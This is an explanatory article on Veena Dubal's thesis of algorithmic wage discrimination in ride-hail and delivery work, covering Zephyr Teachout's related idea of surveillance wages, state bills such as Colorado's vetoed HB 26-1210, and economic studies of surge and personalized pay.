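# Veena Dubal's thesis of algorithmic wage discrimination: reception, influence and criticism

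## What Dubal and Teachout argued

Algorithmic wage discrimination is the use of data and shifting formulas to give individual workers different hourly pay for much the same work. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, introduced the term in 2023 to describe how ride-hail companies such as Uber and Lyft pay their drivers, and how Amazon pays the small firms that deliver its parcels. "Discrimination" is used here as in "price discrimination", which means charging each customer as much as that customer seems willing to pay. It does not require bias against women, a racial group or any other legally protected class. Dubal thinks the law should ban algorithmic wage discrimination. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, had been warning of something close to it since 2021, mostly under the name "surveillance wages".

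Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* first appeared on January 23, 2023, as a draft on SSRN, an online repository for research papers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, published it as a working paper in July, and the *Columbia Law Review* published the final article in November.

Dubal defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying individual workers different hourly wages for "broadly similar work," with wages calculated by "ever-changing formulas using granular data" on a worker's location and behavior, supply and demand, or other factors. She adds that deciding who gets which job counts as setting wages. This follows from measuring pay by the hour. If two drivers each earn $12 a trip, but the app sends one of them three trips in an hour and the other two, the first makes $36 and the second $24.

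### Dynamic and personalized pay

Dubal's definition covers two kinds of pay variation, and much of the later dispute depends on the distinction between them. Dynamic pay changes with time, place, supply and demand, in the same way for every worker. Personalized pay differs between workers offered the same task at the same moment, because of data about each of them. A worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which that person will accept the task, would be the most valuable thing for a company to know, because the company could then offer exactly that amount and keep the rest.

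Two drivers, Ana and Luis, are waiting outside the same station when a request comes in for a ten-mile, twenty-minute trip (the figures are invented). Uber's older rate card paid a fixed amount per mile and per minute. At $1 a mile and 20 cents a minute, either driver would earn $14. Under dynamic pay, Uber might raise that by 50% when demand jumps, and either driver would earn $21. If Uber instead inferred from its records that Ana turns down such trips below $13 while Luis takes them at $10, and offered each driver that amount, that would be personalized pay.

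In the fall of 2022, Uber moved its California drivers from the rate card to upfront pricing, in which an algorithm sets the driver's pay for each trip and the app shows the amount before the driver accepts. Drivers cannot see how the algorithm calculates this amount. Uber could therefore be personalizing pay, but the fare might also depend only on the route and the hour, and Uber has denied that it varies pricing by profiling users. Dubal's term applies whether or not Uber personalizes pay, since even a surge that reached every driver equally would fall under her definition if it resulted in unequal hourly earnings.

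Dubal traces these pay practices to a legal problem. Uber and Lyft treat drivers as independent contractors, and the main legal sign of employment is control over how a person works, so the companies avoid ordering drivers to be anywhere at any time and use money to steer them instead. On top of the base fare, a driver may be offered a "surge", which is extra pay in a busy area, or a "quest", a bonus of perhaps $50 to $200 for finishing a hundred rides in a week. Drivers told Dubal that only some of them got quests and that the amounts differed. She infers that Uber tailors these offers to each driver's habits and income targets. She words this cautiously, as how things "appear", and reasons partly by analogy with consumer pricing. In 2017 Uber's head of product had told Bloomberg that the company used machine learning to estimate what groups of riders would pay on particular routes.

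Her other main case is Amazon, whose delivery contractors depend on bonuses set by an algorithmic scorecard. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had mentioned cameras in delivery vans that wrongly penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and it treated the error as the harm. Dubal objects to the payment system itself, because even an accurate camera would let Amazon monitor people it does not employ and withhold money based on what it recorded.

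### The norms behind wage law

Dubal concedes that American employment law does not forbid algorithmic wage discrimination as long as pay stays above the minimum wage and does not disadvantage a protected group. She bases her case on what she calls the moral economy of work, the expectations about fair pay that labor and social movements wrote into law over more than a century.

One such expectation is that workers can know how an employer calculates their wage. Dubal finds it even in the early twentieth century, when the Supreme Court was striking down minimum-wage laws as an interference with freedom of contract. In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923) the Court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., but Justice George Sutherland conceded that a law requiring employers to pay in money and at regular intervals would be understandable. In *McLean v. Arkansas* (1909) the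 Court had upheld a law against paying miners only for the coal that remained after screening. Dubal calls the principle calculative fairness, meaning that an employer may not introduce a new and obscure instrument that reduces pay. She thinks an opaque pay algorithm violates it much as the screen did. The comparison fits opacity better than variation, because the Arkansas miners were paid by weight, so their hourly pay must have varied too, and the law secured only the fair weighing of their coal. Dubal has to rely on later minimum-wage laws, above all the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, to support an expectation of predictable hourly pay.

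Dubal draws the expectation of equality from the Equal Pay Act of 1963. The Act concerns only differences between the sexes, but she reads a wider principle into it, that people in one firm should get the same pay for the same work. She argues that Congress had no need to spell this out for men because men doing comparable work already earned comparable amounts. She also cites a study by Uber's chief economist, Jonathan Hall, and four colleagues, which found that women driving for Uber earned about seven percent less than men, although neither the pay formula nor the dispatch algorithm took account of gender. Hall and his colleagues attributed the gap to driving speed, experience with the app, and differences in surge pay and idle time. Dubal replies that Uber chose a pay structure that rewards those things.

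Dubal argues that two state laws legalized algorithmic wage discrimination. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others backed the $223 million campaign for the first, Proposition 22, a 2020 California ballot initiative. It guarantees drivers 120 percent of the local minimum wage, but only for "engaged time", which starts when the app assigns a trip, so waiting for one is unpaid. Dubal cites an estimate, from a consultants' memo to Uber and Lyft, that drivers spend roughly 40 percent of their time on the job waiting. By that estimate, the guarantee comes to 72 percent of the minimum wage (1.2 × 0.6) for each hour on the app. A driver who got no trips in a whole shift could lawfully earn nothing. Washington State's 2022 law, which Uber negotiated with a local of the Teamsters union, requires $1.17 a mile and 34 cents a minute, with at least $3 a trip, and also leaves waiting unpaid.

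"Legalized" is a strong word for what these laws did. As they stood in 2023, both permitted unpaid waiting, which matters to Dubal because a company can lengthen one driver's wait and shorten another's. But by her own account, neither law addresses data collection or individual bonuses. Washington's per-mile and per-minute rates also look much like the rate card that California drivers had lost.

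### Unfairness, trickery and "gamblification"

To describe the harms, Dubal draws on more than eight years of fieldwork among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organizing in the San Francisco Bay Area. This fieldwork is good evidence of how drivers live with the pay system, but weaker evidence of what the software does.

Dubal uses the term "calculative unfairness" for drivers' complaint that pay varied over time and between drivers for no reason they could see. Nicole Moore, who started driving for Lyft because of a bad mortgage, made about $200 a day at first and $150 within two months, and later had trouble reaching $100. Adil, a Syrian refugee, took out a car loan after friends showed him screenshots of their earnings. He worked three days at a stretch in San Francisco, sleeping in the car, and still could not make his rent. He kept going partly because his friends seemed to manage. Dubal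 thinks such comparisons also make drivers harder to organize, because each suspects that the others have found a way to earn more. Many drivers did not know what they earned. The driver group Rideshare Drivers United and the National Equity Atlas, a research project, collected records from 55 California drivers in late 2021 and calculated that they averaged $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. Moore recalled that when the driver group showed the result to 65 drivers, nobody believed it at first.

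The charge of trickery is that the app works against the driver. A driver named Domingo had finished 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus, which he had budgeted for groceries. He then waited 45 minutes for the last ride, at ten at night in a popular area. He felt that the app was passing him over for drivers who were further from a bonus and so cheaper to use, but said he had no way to verify this. In *The House Always Wins*, a blog post on the article, Dubal calls the wait "an engineered outcome", which his testimony can't establish. Only Uber's dispatch records could show whether he was unlucky. The suspicion was widespread, and came up 28 times in her interviews and notes between 2020 and 2022. Drivers also texted each other warnings about "fake surges", which drew cars to an area and then vanished.

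Earlier researchers had written about the "gamification" of platform work, with its points and badges. The drivers in Dubal's study talked about casinos, and she calls what they described "gamblification". A very good fare turns up now and then, sometimes just as a driver is thinking of quitting, and the hope of another keeps that driver on the road. She argues that large, well-financed companies should not make this kind of risk a condition of work. This part of her case does not depend on personalized pay, because erratic surge pricing that applied equally to every driver would still be a gamble.

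### Why Dubal wants a ban

Drivers in Europe had already tried to find out how their pay was set. James Farrar, a former Uber driver in Britain, founded Worker Info Exchange to make use of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European law that gives people rights over their personal data and over automated decisions about them. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court held that Uber must explain how it uses drivers' data and profiling in setting pay. Dubal values such cases as a way to build workers' power and draw public attention, but she doubts that they can change pay, because a driver who learns the formula gains no power to alter it and companies revise their software faster than courts can rule.

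Dubal has similar doubts about data cooperatives, in which workers collect and pool their own records. The Driver's Seat Cooperative in the United States helps drivers calculate their true hourly earnings and sells pooled data to cities and transport agencies. What drivers learn becomes outdated when the algorithm changes. The cooperative also relies for automatic tracking on Argyle, a data broker that itself sells gig workers' data. Data cooperatives also take data collection for granted, whereas Dubal would prefer to end it, an aim she calls "data abolition".

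So she proposes a nonwaivable ban, which workers could not sign away by accepting the app's terms. In *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, an essay for Equitable Growth, she argues that making drivers employees would not be enough. Employees get a wage floor, overtime and the right to organize, but their employer could still personalize any pay above the floor. She cites as precedent the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936, an antitrust law that bars sellers from charging competing buyers different prices for the same commodity. She invokes only the spirit of the act because it may not cover services.

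The scope of the ban is unclear. One version in the law review article would let ride-hail and delivery firms use distance, driving time, location and time of day to set pay, on top of a uniform minimum for every hour of work. But elsewhere Dubal includes "digitalized piece pay" in the ban, which could rule out algorithmic pay by the ride altogether. She leaves for further work whether the ban should cover all industries, whether it should apply only to companies with a controlling market share, as Teachout had suggested, and whether it should allow algorithmic rate changes that apply to everyone or bonuses offered equally to every worker. Depending on the answers, the ban might end little more than individual offers, or it might end most variable pay that software calculates.

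### Teachout's surveillance wages

Teachout came to the subject from antimonopoly law. In a lecture at DePaul University in April 2021 she spoke of "labor price discrimination". She used the phrase "surveillance wages" in *When Big Brother Is Your Boss* (2022), an essay for *The Nation*, and predicted that within ten years people would come to accept constantly changing, individually shaped pay unless somebody stopped it. One of her examples, the meat processor Tyson Foods, does not involve apps. Tyson gives chicken farmers individual and changing terms, and its contracts forbid them to compare what they get. Technology companies can do the same with far better data. Employers will use it, she wrote, to find "the breaking point of each worker", a harsher term for the reservation wage, and pay that much and no more.

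Teachout's *Algorithmic Personalized Wages* (2023), an article in the journal *Politics & Society*, sorts the practices into five forms. She illustrated them that November in *Surveillance Wages*, a post on the same law blog as Dubal's. The name of the first form includes "Taylorism", which refers to Frederick Taylor, who broke factory work into small tasks that managers could measure.

| Form | What happens to pay | Teachout's example |
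|---|---|---|
| Extreme Taylorism | Constant monitoring ties pay closely to output | Amazon can track where workers are and dock pay for long breaks in real time |
| Gamification | Games, bonuses and demerits prod people to work | Amazon warehouse games, where one worker reported that success brought "Swag Bucks" to spend on purchases |
| Behavioral price discrimination | Personal data serves to predict how a worker will respond | An employer could offer less to a worker in debt, who is less free to leave |
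| Dynamic labor pricing | Pay rises when labor is scarce or demand is high | Care workers on gig platforms earn different amounts at different times of day |
| Experimentation | The firm varies pay to see what happens | Instacart went from a flat rate per item to a formula that workers could not follow |

Teachout acknowledged that the evidence for these five techniques was uneven. She had the least information on behavioral price discrimination, which is the closest of the five to personalized pay. Her example of the indebted worker describes something that the law mostly fails to prevent, but she did not report a case of it. Dynamic labor pricing need not be personalized. She assumed that the techniques were "not yet the norm" and that companies were putting the infrastructure for them in place.

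Teachout's main worry is political. Workers whose pay keeps shifting cannot tell whether the latest change is a reward, a punishment, an experiment or a response to low demand. She calls their condition "rational paranoia" and argues that it makes them careful about what they say. These workers also vote, sit on juries and argue in public, and an employer can silence them without punishing anyone if they know that it could. She cites a survey in which 16 percent of workers said they had experienced or witnessed political retaliation on the job. The survey concerns retaliation in general and does not link it to pay algorithms, and she grants that nobody knows how far employers deliberately track workers' politics. She also argues that pay algorithms weaken solidarity, because workers on different and secret terms have less in common to bargain over.

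Teachout told Daniel Drake of the *New York Review of Books* in 2022 that asking workers for consent would not help, because employers could use their power to get it. She wants outright bans on collecting certain data, and a rule that employers, especially large ones, set pay by job on a structured scale. She would also explore limits on first-degree labor price discrimination, which means paying each worker exactly their reservation wage, the lowest they would accept. She also wants stronger antitrust enforcement, up to breaking up the largest companies. The antitrust proposal makes sense because of monopsony power, which is an employer's power to pay less than a competitive wage when workers have few good alternatives. Knowing a worker's reservation wage is much less useful to an employer when a rival is offering more.

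### Where the two accounts part

Teachout described the practice in public before Dubal did, and Dubal cites both the 2021 lecture and the five forms. Dubal added the drivers' testimony, the legal history and the argument that handing out work is part of setting pay. Teachout draws mostly on journalism, surveys and company practice, and her claims are largely forecasts about the whole economy. Dubal starts from one industry she knows closely and expects the practice to spread to others, including nursing and retail. Teachout treats minute-by-minute monitoring as an extreme form of Taylorism, while Dubal thinks the platforms have reversed Taylor's approach, because he wanted workers to know the rules and because a company that pays nothing for waiting has little reason to save its drivers' time.

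Dubal also reduces the five forms to two. In the first, which she finds mostly among employees, pay depends on productivity alone. In the second, which she finds mostly among contractors, companies set pay using productivity, supply, demand and personal data to keep labor costs down. The drawback of this simplification is that it puts dynamic and personalized pay back into a single category.

Dubal's and Teachout's remedies overlap on data collection. Teachout would also target the employer's market power as well as the pay practice, while Dubal concentrates on the practice and leaves open whether market share should matter.

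Teachout called these practices "pricing" in her lecture, and Dubal also objects to that word. She argues that Americans have learned to see price controls as meddling with the free market but accept minimum-wage and overtime laws as ordinary, so anyone who hopes to regulate drivers' pay should call it a wage. Her choice is openly strategic, but it also rests on a factual claim. In the summary of a talk at the American Bar Foundation, *Myth & Measurement of Wages in Digitalized Labor Management*, she rejects the idea that variable pay reflects a "natural labor price" that software works out from supply and demand, and sees it instead as a technique for managing workers. Variable pay could both reflect supply and demand and manage workers, as a surge that steers drivers toward waiting passengers probably does.

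## How scholars, drivers and lawmakers took up the idea

Dubal wanted to talk about wages because she expected Americans to resist anything that looked like price control. Most of the campaigners and lawmakers who adopted her idea have instead tied it to surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set an individual price for a consumer. They have asked for a single ban on both practices. Maryland and New Jersey have since restricted surveillance pricing in grocery stores. As of December 2026, no state appears to have enacted a limit on personalized pay.

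### From drivers' complaints to a campaign

Drivers were fighting hidden pay formulas before Dubal named the problem. In June 2022, seven months before her draft appeared, three California drivers backed by Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber and Lyft under state antitrust law. They argued that companies that call their drivers independent businesses may not also fix the fares those businesses charge. They asked for transparent pay by the mile, minute or trip in place of hidden algorithms. The suit came too early to show Dubal's influence, and if anything, drivers influenced her, since her article relies on what organizing drivers had told her.

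Worker organizations later adopted her analysis more readily than her phrase. In the February 2025 report *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages*, Dubal and Teachout (2025) joined thirteen organizations in calling on states to ban both practices. The organizations included the National Employment Law Project, the worker group Coworker, and Towards Justice, the nonprofit law firm that represented the drivers in the 2022 suit. The report repeats the drivers' legal theory, suggesting that controlling the pay of supposedly independent workers may violate state antitrust law. The phrase "algorithmic price and wage discrimination" appears only in a footnote, as one of several other names for the practice.

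Dubal and Teachout start from the claim that companies can use the same technique on shoppers and workers. A company collects data about a person, infers the most that person will pay or the least they will accept, and sets the price or wage accordingly. The argument is stronger for wages, as Dubal and Teachout point out. A shopper can often go to another store when a price rises, but a worker who needs the income for necessities can't easily quit, and many labor markets have few employers.

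They also have a good answer to the shortage of evidence. Companies conceal how they set pay, so workers could rarely enforce a law that made them prove market power, harm to competition or an unequal effect on a protected group. A ban should therefore not require proof of any of these. A company that claimed an exception would have to prove that the exception applied, because the company holds the data and the code.

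The proposal is narrower than Dubal's original definition. It would let companies adjust wages to market conditions, so most dynamic pay would stay legal, including the erratic surges she likens to gambling. The proposal keeps other parts of her thesis. The ban would cover contractors as well as employees, and "wages" would include terms such as scheduling that directly affect what a worker earns.

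The report is less careful about how common the practice is. It finds "even more evidence" that surveillance wages are ubiquitous than that surveillance prices are, and begins with the millions of people whose pay is already set by algorithms. But algorithms set the pay of every Uber driver on upfront pricing, whether or not Uber personalizes the offers. The report also claims there is reason to think Uber and Lyft use intimate data to find the lowest pay a driver might accept. It cites Dubal's 2023 article for this, in which she had worded the inference cautiously. Some of the most striking examples are hypothetical, such as a worker who gets less because she took out an online payday loan.

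The report also argues that immigrants and workers from subordinated racial groups often get lower rates because opaque algorithms exploit their vulnerability. That may be true, but Dubal's term does not depend on it. Some popular accounts go further and describe algorithmic wage discrimination as software that is biased against women or minorities. This changes both the term's meaning and the remedy, because removing the bias would then solve the problem.

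### Corrections from sympathetic writers

*Unfair and Deceptive Pay* (Madoff, 2026) accepts that the danger is real but denies that the practice is common. The article appeared in volume 44 of *Law & Inequality*, a University of Minnesota journal, and uses Teachout's term, algorithmic personalized wages. Madoff thinks these wages matter because they contain "the kernel of a harsh future for workers," in which only employers control powerful tools for bargaining hard.

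Earlier writers had looked mainly to antitrust law for remedies. Madoff thinks consumer protection law deserves equally serious consideration, particularly federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive acts and practices. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to their decision. A worker would not need to show that the employer dominated a market. Dubal and Teachout had briefly argued that state laws of this kind should protect both contractors and employees. The approach has some precedent, as Uber paid $20 million in 2017 to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had exaggerated what drivers could earn.

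Madoff calls the approach "viable, if limited." It would be hard to accuse a company of deception if it openly told drivers that it personalized their pay, and the company could argue under the unfairness test that the benefits outweighed the harm. The correction also applies more to Teachout, who wanted stronger antitrust enforcement, than to Dubal.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, a policy memo from June 2026, also acknowledges that surveillance wages may not be widespread outside gig work, and treats this as a reason to act early. But the memo shifts the subject somewhat, because most of its cases come from payroll and timekeeping software: automatic deductions for meal breaks that workers say they missed, wage errors that led to a $15 million settlement after Oregon adopted a new payroll system,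 and unpaid hours after a ransomware attack on the timekeeping company Kronos. None of these involved an employer offering someone less because of what it had inferred about that person.

The memo's approach would give inspectors something they could use. Employers would have to log every automated change to a worker's pay, along with the rule that triggered it and the source of the data. If the records were missing, the law would presume that the worker's reasonable account was right. The logs would expose plain mistakes as well as personalized pay where it existed. The drawback is that "surveillance pay" starts to cover ordinary payroll failures, which wage law already forbids.

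### Colorado's House Bill 1210

In July 2025 Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, both Democrats, introduced H.R. 4640, the Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act, which would ban the use of surveillance data to set individual prices or wages. "Wage fixing" usually means collusion among employers to hold pay down, so the title is a little misleading. Congress has not passed the bill, and the idea made the most progress in Colorado.

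The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026) would have barred companies from using a "price or wage setting algorithm" to decide what to offer an individual worker or consumer. The term covered any software that analyzed surveillance data and was a substantial factor in the offer. The bill defined surveillance data as information related to people's personal characteristics, online behavior or biometrics that was obtained by observing them or drawing inferences about them. Companies could not have avoided the ban by sorting people into groups or tiers. The bill covered contractors but not government workers.

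"Wage" included bonuses and any "task assignments that have a direct impact on earnings". This matches Dubal's argument that handing out work is part of setting pay.

A company could pay people different amounts if it could prove that it met two conditions. First, it had to base the difference solely on data about the individual worker that was directly related to seniority or to the tasks the worker was hired for, including performance and new business brought in. Second, it had to explain in plain language, before hiring and to everyone whose pay the algorithm affected, what data the algorithm considered and how. The company also had to publish procedures for keeping the data accurate, answering workers' questions about particular wages, and letting workers challenge errors.

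Suppose Uber offered Luis $10 for the station trip and Ana $13 because its records showed that he accepted lower fares. The bill would probably have prohibited this, although Uber might have argued that a driver's record of accepting trips was performance data. Amazon's scorecard for delivery drivers would have been more likely to remain legal, if Amazon disclosed how it worked, because it measures how well drivers do their job. So the bill might have allowed one of the two pay systems that Dubal criticizes most.

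The bill's treatment of surge pay is unclear. It expressly allowed prices to fluctuate with supply and demand, but its wage section had no such exception. The ban would not have covered surge pay calculated without personal data, but it might have covered surge pay that used each driver's location, because the bill defined personal characteristics broadly enough to include location.

The bill's connection to Dubal is documented, though indirect. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gov. Polis's Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech* (2026) describes the group's state policy director, Pat Garofalo, as "deeply involved in the crafting and passage" of the bill. The group had published the 2025 report with Dubal and Teachout, as had the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which testified for the bill. The bill's broad definition of wages, its coverage of contractors and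 the burden of proof it places on companies all follow the report's recommendations.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), the House first passed the bill by 39 votes to 24 in March. The Senate passed an amended version by 19 to 15 on May 6, and the House approved that version by 41 to 23 the next day. No Republican voted for it, Klamann reported in the *Denver Post* article *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes 'surveillance pricing' bill prioritized by legislative Democrats*.

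Business groups asked Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, to veto HB 26-1210. In *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*, Richards (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the bill's broad definition of surveillance data threatened "commonplace, beneficial pricing and compensation tools". But his examples of benefits were targeted discounts, loyalty rewards and offers to returning customers, and he named no compensation tool. He also objected that letting individuals sue would encourage abusive litigation. The trade group TechNet similarly raised concerns about the bill's effect on loyalty discounts and dynamic pricing, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado HB 26-1210 Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing and Wage Setting* (2026).

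### The veto, and what it said about wages

Polis vetoed the bill on June 2, 2026. In the passages of his letter that reporters quoted, he mentioned wages only alongside prices. He wrote that the bill would "capture any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount," as Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) reported, including harmless technology that benefits "consumers and workers". His specific complaints were about the prices shoppers pay. He objected that the bill "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices," and that its list of exceptions might omit some acceptable discounts.

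The word "incidentally" is inaccurate, because the bill defined a substantial factor as "more than a de minimis or incidental factor". Polis's point about discounts was better supported. The bill exempted loyalty programs and discounts with public eligibility rules, but it would generally have stopped a store from using someone's browsing history to offer that person an individual discount.

He could have made the same argument about pay. According to the 2025 report, Amedisys, a home health company, uses software to predict which employees are likely to leave. If an employer used such a prediction to offer one nurse a raise, the bill would probably have forbidden it, because the raise would be based on the risk of quitting rather than on seniority or job performance. The public debate over the bill barely addressed the economic question of whether workers would gain or lose overall from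 personalized offers.

Polis gave one reason that applied directly to workers. He said Senate Bill 26-189, which he had recently signed, would give consumers and workers more transparency when an automated decision led to an unfair price or wage, as Colorado Politics reported in *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages*. He added that companies could also be held accountable under the state's anti-discrimination act, but by Dubal's account neither law would be enough.

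The bill's supporters also talked mostly about prices. Senator Iman Jodeh, a sponsor, mentioned the chance "to negotiate for a good wage," but her main example was a parent who urgently needs diapers or medication. Her co-sponsor, Representative Javier Mabrey, said that nearly 80 percent of Coloradans supported a ban on using their data to set the prices they pay, but that figure did not measure support for a wage ban. EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) discussed pay as well as prices, but answered Polis by defending the bill's exemptions for discounts. George Slover of the Center for Democracy & Technology was unusual in giving workers equal weight, saying in Gizmodo's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Ban* that the bill would have stopped companies from sizing up how susceptible people were to "paying higher prices and accepting lower wages".

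Covering wages and prices in the same bill exposed the wage ban to objections that had little to do with work. Before the veto, Polis's office said the bill might "interfere with the free functioning of markets," the kind of objection Dubal hoped to avoid by speaking of wages. The bill's legal form also treated pay as a kind of price, because it would have made personalized wages a deceptive trade practice under consumer law.

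A separate wage bill might not have become law either. Polis has vetoed other regulation of business, including a 2025 bill against rent-setting software, and the Chamber's complaints about vague definitions and private lawsuits would have applied to a wage bill too. The pairing probably helped the bill pass the legislature, where Democrats presented it as part of their program on the cost of living.

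### Wage bills in other states

Limits on wage-setting can fail even when they are not combined with limits on pricing, as happened in California. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated AI in decisions about wages, hiring, discipline and much else. He objected to its notification requirements, according to *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws* (Cardman, 2025). Its successor, SB 947, at first went further on pay. As of June 2026, according to a California Legislature analysis, it would have stopped employers from using individualized worker data to inform compensation unless they could justify the resulting differences.

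Lawmakers appear to have removed that limit before the bill passed. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes SB 947 as dealing, by September, with automated discipline and dismissal. Newsom signed it on September 30 with three other workplace laws. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that one restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions, which would deny employers one kind of data for setting pay. As it describes them, none of the laws limits personalized pay itself.

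In early 2026, New York legislators introduced two bills that dealt only with wages and would amend the labor law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8872* (2026) would prohibit "algorithmic wage-setting", and its *Senate Bill 9132* (2026) would prohibit "surveillance wages". The second uses Teachout's phrase, but that does not show that she contributed to it. Neither bill appears to have become law. A bill to ban surveillance pricing, however, reached the governor in June, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*, and the New York City Council approved its own price ban in November.

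The first price laws mostly cover groceries. Maryland's, signed in April 2026, applies to grocery stores, and the American Economic Liberties Project complains that it has a loophole for customers who consent. Maryland also had a wage bill, House Bill 148, which the Federation of American Scientists recommends as a model. New Jersey followed in July with the Fair Price Protection Act, which MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) also describes as a grocery measure. In California, a price bill had still not passed in August, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* (2026).

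Colorado may be the first state to vote again on wages. Polis leaves office in January 2027, and EPIC has urged the legislature to pass the bill again. Truthout's *Democratic Colorado Governor Vetoes Historic Surveillance Pricing Bill* reported Mabrey's promise that "we'll be back next session." Mabrey has also asked the Democrats running for governor whether they would sign the bill.

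## The economic case for variable and personalized pay

For about a decade, economists have studied how variable pay affects workers, largely with data from Uber, but few wrote in response to Dubal. Kala (2026) does respond to her in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, a preliminary draft from the University of California, Irvine, where Dubal also teaches. The paper also discusses Teachout. Kala accepts that pay algorithms can hurt drivers but questions "blanket bans" because they might make the market less efficient. Kala would rather tax the platforms' profits and share the money among workers, or make it easier for rival platforms to enter.

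The economic case is that surge pay can move drivers to where riders are waiting, pay by output can encourage effort, and personalized offers can bring in workers whom a single wage would leave out. Only the third argument supports setting pay individually.

### Surge pay

Research on surge pricing bears on Dubal's thesis even though it isn't about personalized pay. There is good evidence that surge pricing influences where drivers go. In *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, which Uber published on its research site, Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) used an outage in Uber's system to measure the effect of the map that shows drivers where prices are high. Seeing the map explained 10 to 60 percent of drivers' decisions about where to go and raised their revenue on surge trips by up to 70 percent.

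Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber's data to model the same market under surge pricing and under uniform pricing, in which fares depend only on a trip's distance and duration. In the model, for every $100 of Uber's gross revenue, surge pricing left riders $3.57 better off, drivers 98 cents worse off and Uber 50 cents worse off in current profits, for an overall gain of $2.15.

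In an earlier draft of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2020) explained why surge pricing hurts drivers. The data covered about half a million trips in central Houston in March and April 2017. Surge pricing shortened riders' wait for a car and drivers' wait between trips, but an hour saved was worth much more to someone hurrying to the airport than to a driver who cleared a little over the minimum wage. It also gave scarce cars to the riders who would pay most for them, which helped only riders. Finally, it let Uber lower its ordinary fare, and with it the average price, which reduced drivers' earnings. If Uber charged one price at all hours, it would have to keep that price high to avoid running short of drivers at busy times.

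The best-known study of surge pricing supports it as good for the market as a whole but gives drivers some grounds for complaint, as Castillo acknowledged in the draft. Drivers who work long hours lose most, especially women. People like Adil, who slept in his car between shifts, are among those who lose. Tang's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* reports a similar split in two Chinese cities. Under surge pricing, full-time drivers earned 7.8 percent less a week, while part-time drivers worked 17 percent more hours and earned 21.3 percent more.

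Castillo's figures may not describe Uber today. Lyft was absent from Houston during the period he studied, so he could not say how competition would change the result. Drivers also received a share of the fare in 2017, so their pay rose when riders paid more. According to the National Employment Law Project's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft’s Predatory ‘Take Rates’* (2025), Uber and Lyft ended that arrangement in 2022 and now calculate fares and driver pay separately, so drivers may receive none of the increase when fares surge.

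### Flexible hours and pay by output

Platforms argue that drivers value being able to work when they like. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility*, used a large field experiment at Uber to estimate how drivers' reservation wages vary between people and over time. This variation makes flexible hours valuable. A parent might drive for $15 an hour on most afternoons but want $50 on the day a child is ill, and with flexible hours the parent can stay home that day.

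Jonathan D. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, reviews the evidence on how much drivers value flexible hours. (Hall teaches at the University of Alabama and is not the Uber economist of the same name.) By one estimate, the median Uber driver's surplus, meaning pay above the lowest amount the driver would accept, is more than twice as large with flexible work as with fixed hours. In a call-center experiment, by contrast, the average worker would give up little pay for flexibility, so Uber probably attracts people who value it unusually highly. Some of them use it as insurance, and driving replaced 73 percent of the income that drivers lost from their main jobs. This research compares chosen hours with fixed hours, so it does not show that drivers value a pay rate that keeps changing.

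Another argument for paying by output is that people may work less hard when paid by the hour. Herbst (2025) tested this in *Insurance and Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* with about 3,000 online workers who typed out handwritten sentences for five minutes. He offered most of them a choice between three cents per correct sentence and a flat payment, set at random at the equivalent of $1.20 to $21 an hour. The random offers let him separate the effect of hourly pay from the tendency of slower workers to choose it. Hourly pay reduced the value of workers' output by 6.32 percent of the average, or about 50 cents an hour.

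Herbst was not responding to Dubal, and his results support her thesis about as much as they support the platforms' case. He estimates that 61 percent of the workers would have given up some expected earnings for a fixed wage, but that only 54 percent would get one in a competitive market, because employers who offer fixed wages tend to attract less productive workers. He sees fixed pay as a kind of insurance that the market undersupplies, and on his account a 14 percent tax on performance-based pay could be worthwhile. His piece rate was also the same for everyone and known in advance, so the experiment supports paying by output but not using a hidden formula to do so.

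It is also unclear how closely typing resembles driving. Hall notes that piece rates can lead workers to neglect whatever is hard to measure. In ride-hailing this includes safety, so a driver who speeds up by 6 percent has not necessarily done a better job.

### Personalized offers

Kala argues that personalized pay can attract more drivers and get riders cars sooner. A platform that pays everyone the same must choose between a low wage, which some drivers refuse, and a high one, which it must also pay to people who would have worked for less. A platform that can estimate the lowest wage each driver would accept can offer more only to those who would refuse the low wage. Kala reports gains of this kind in data from Uber drivers.

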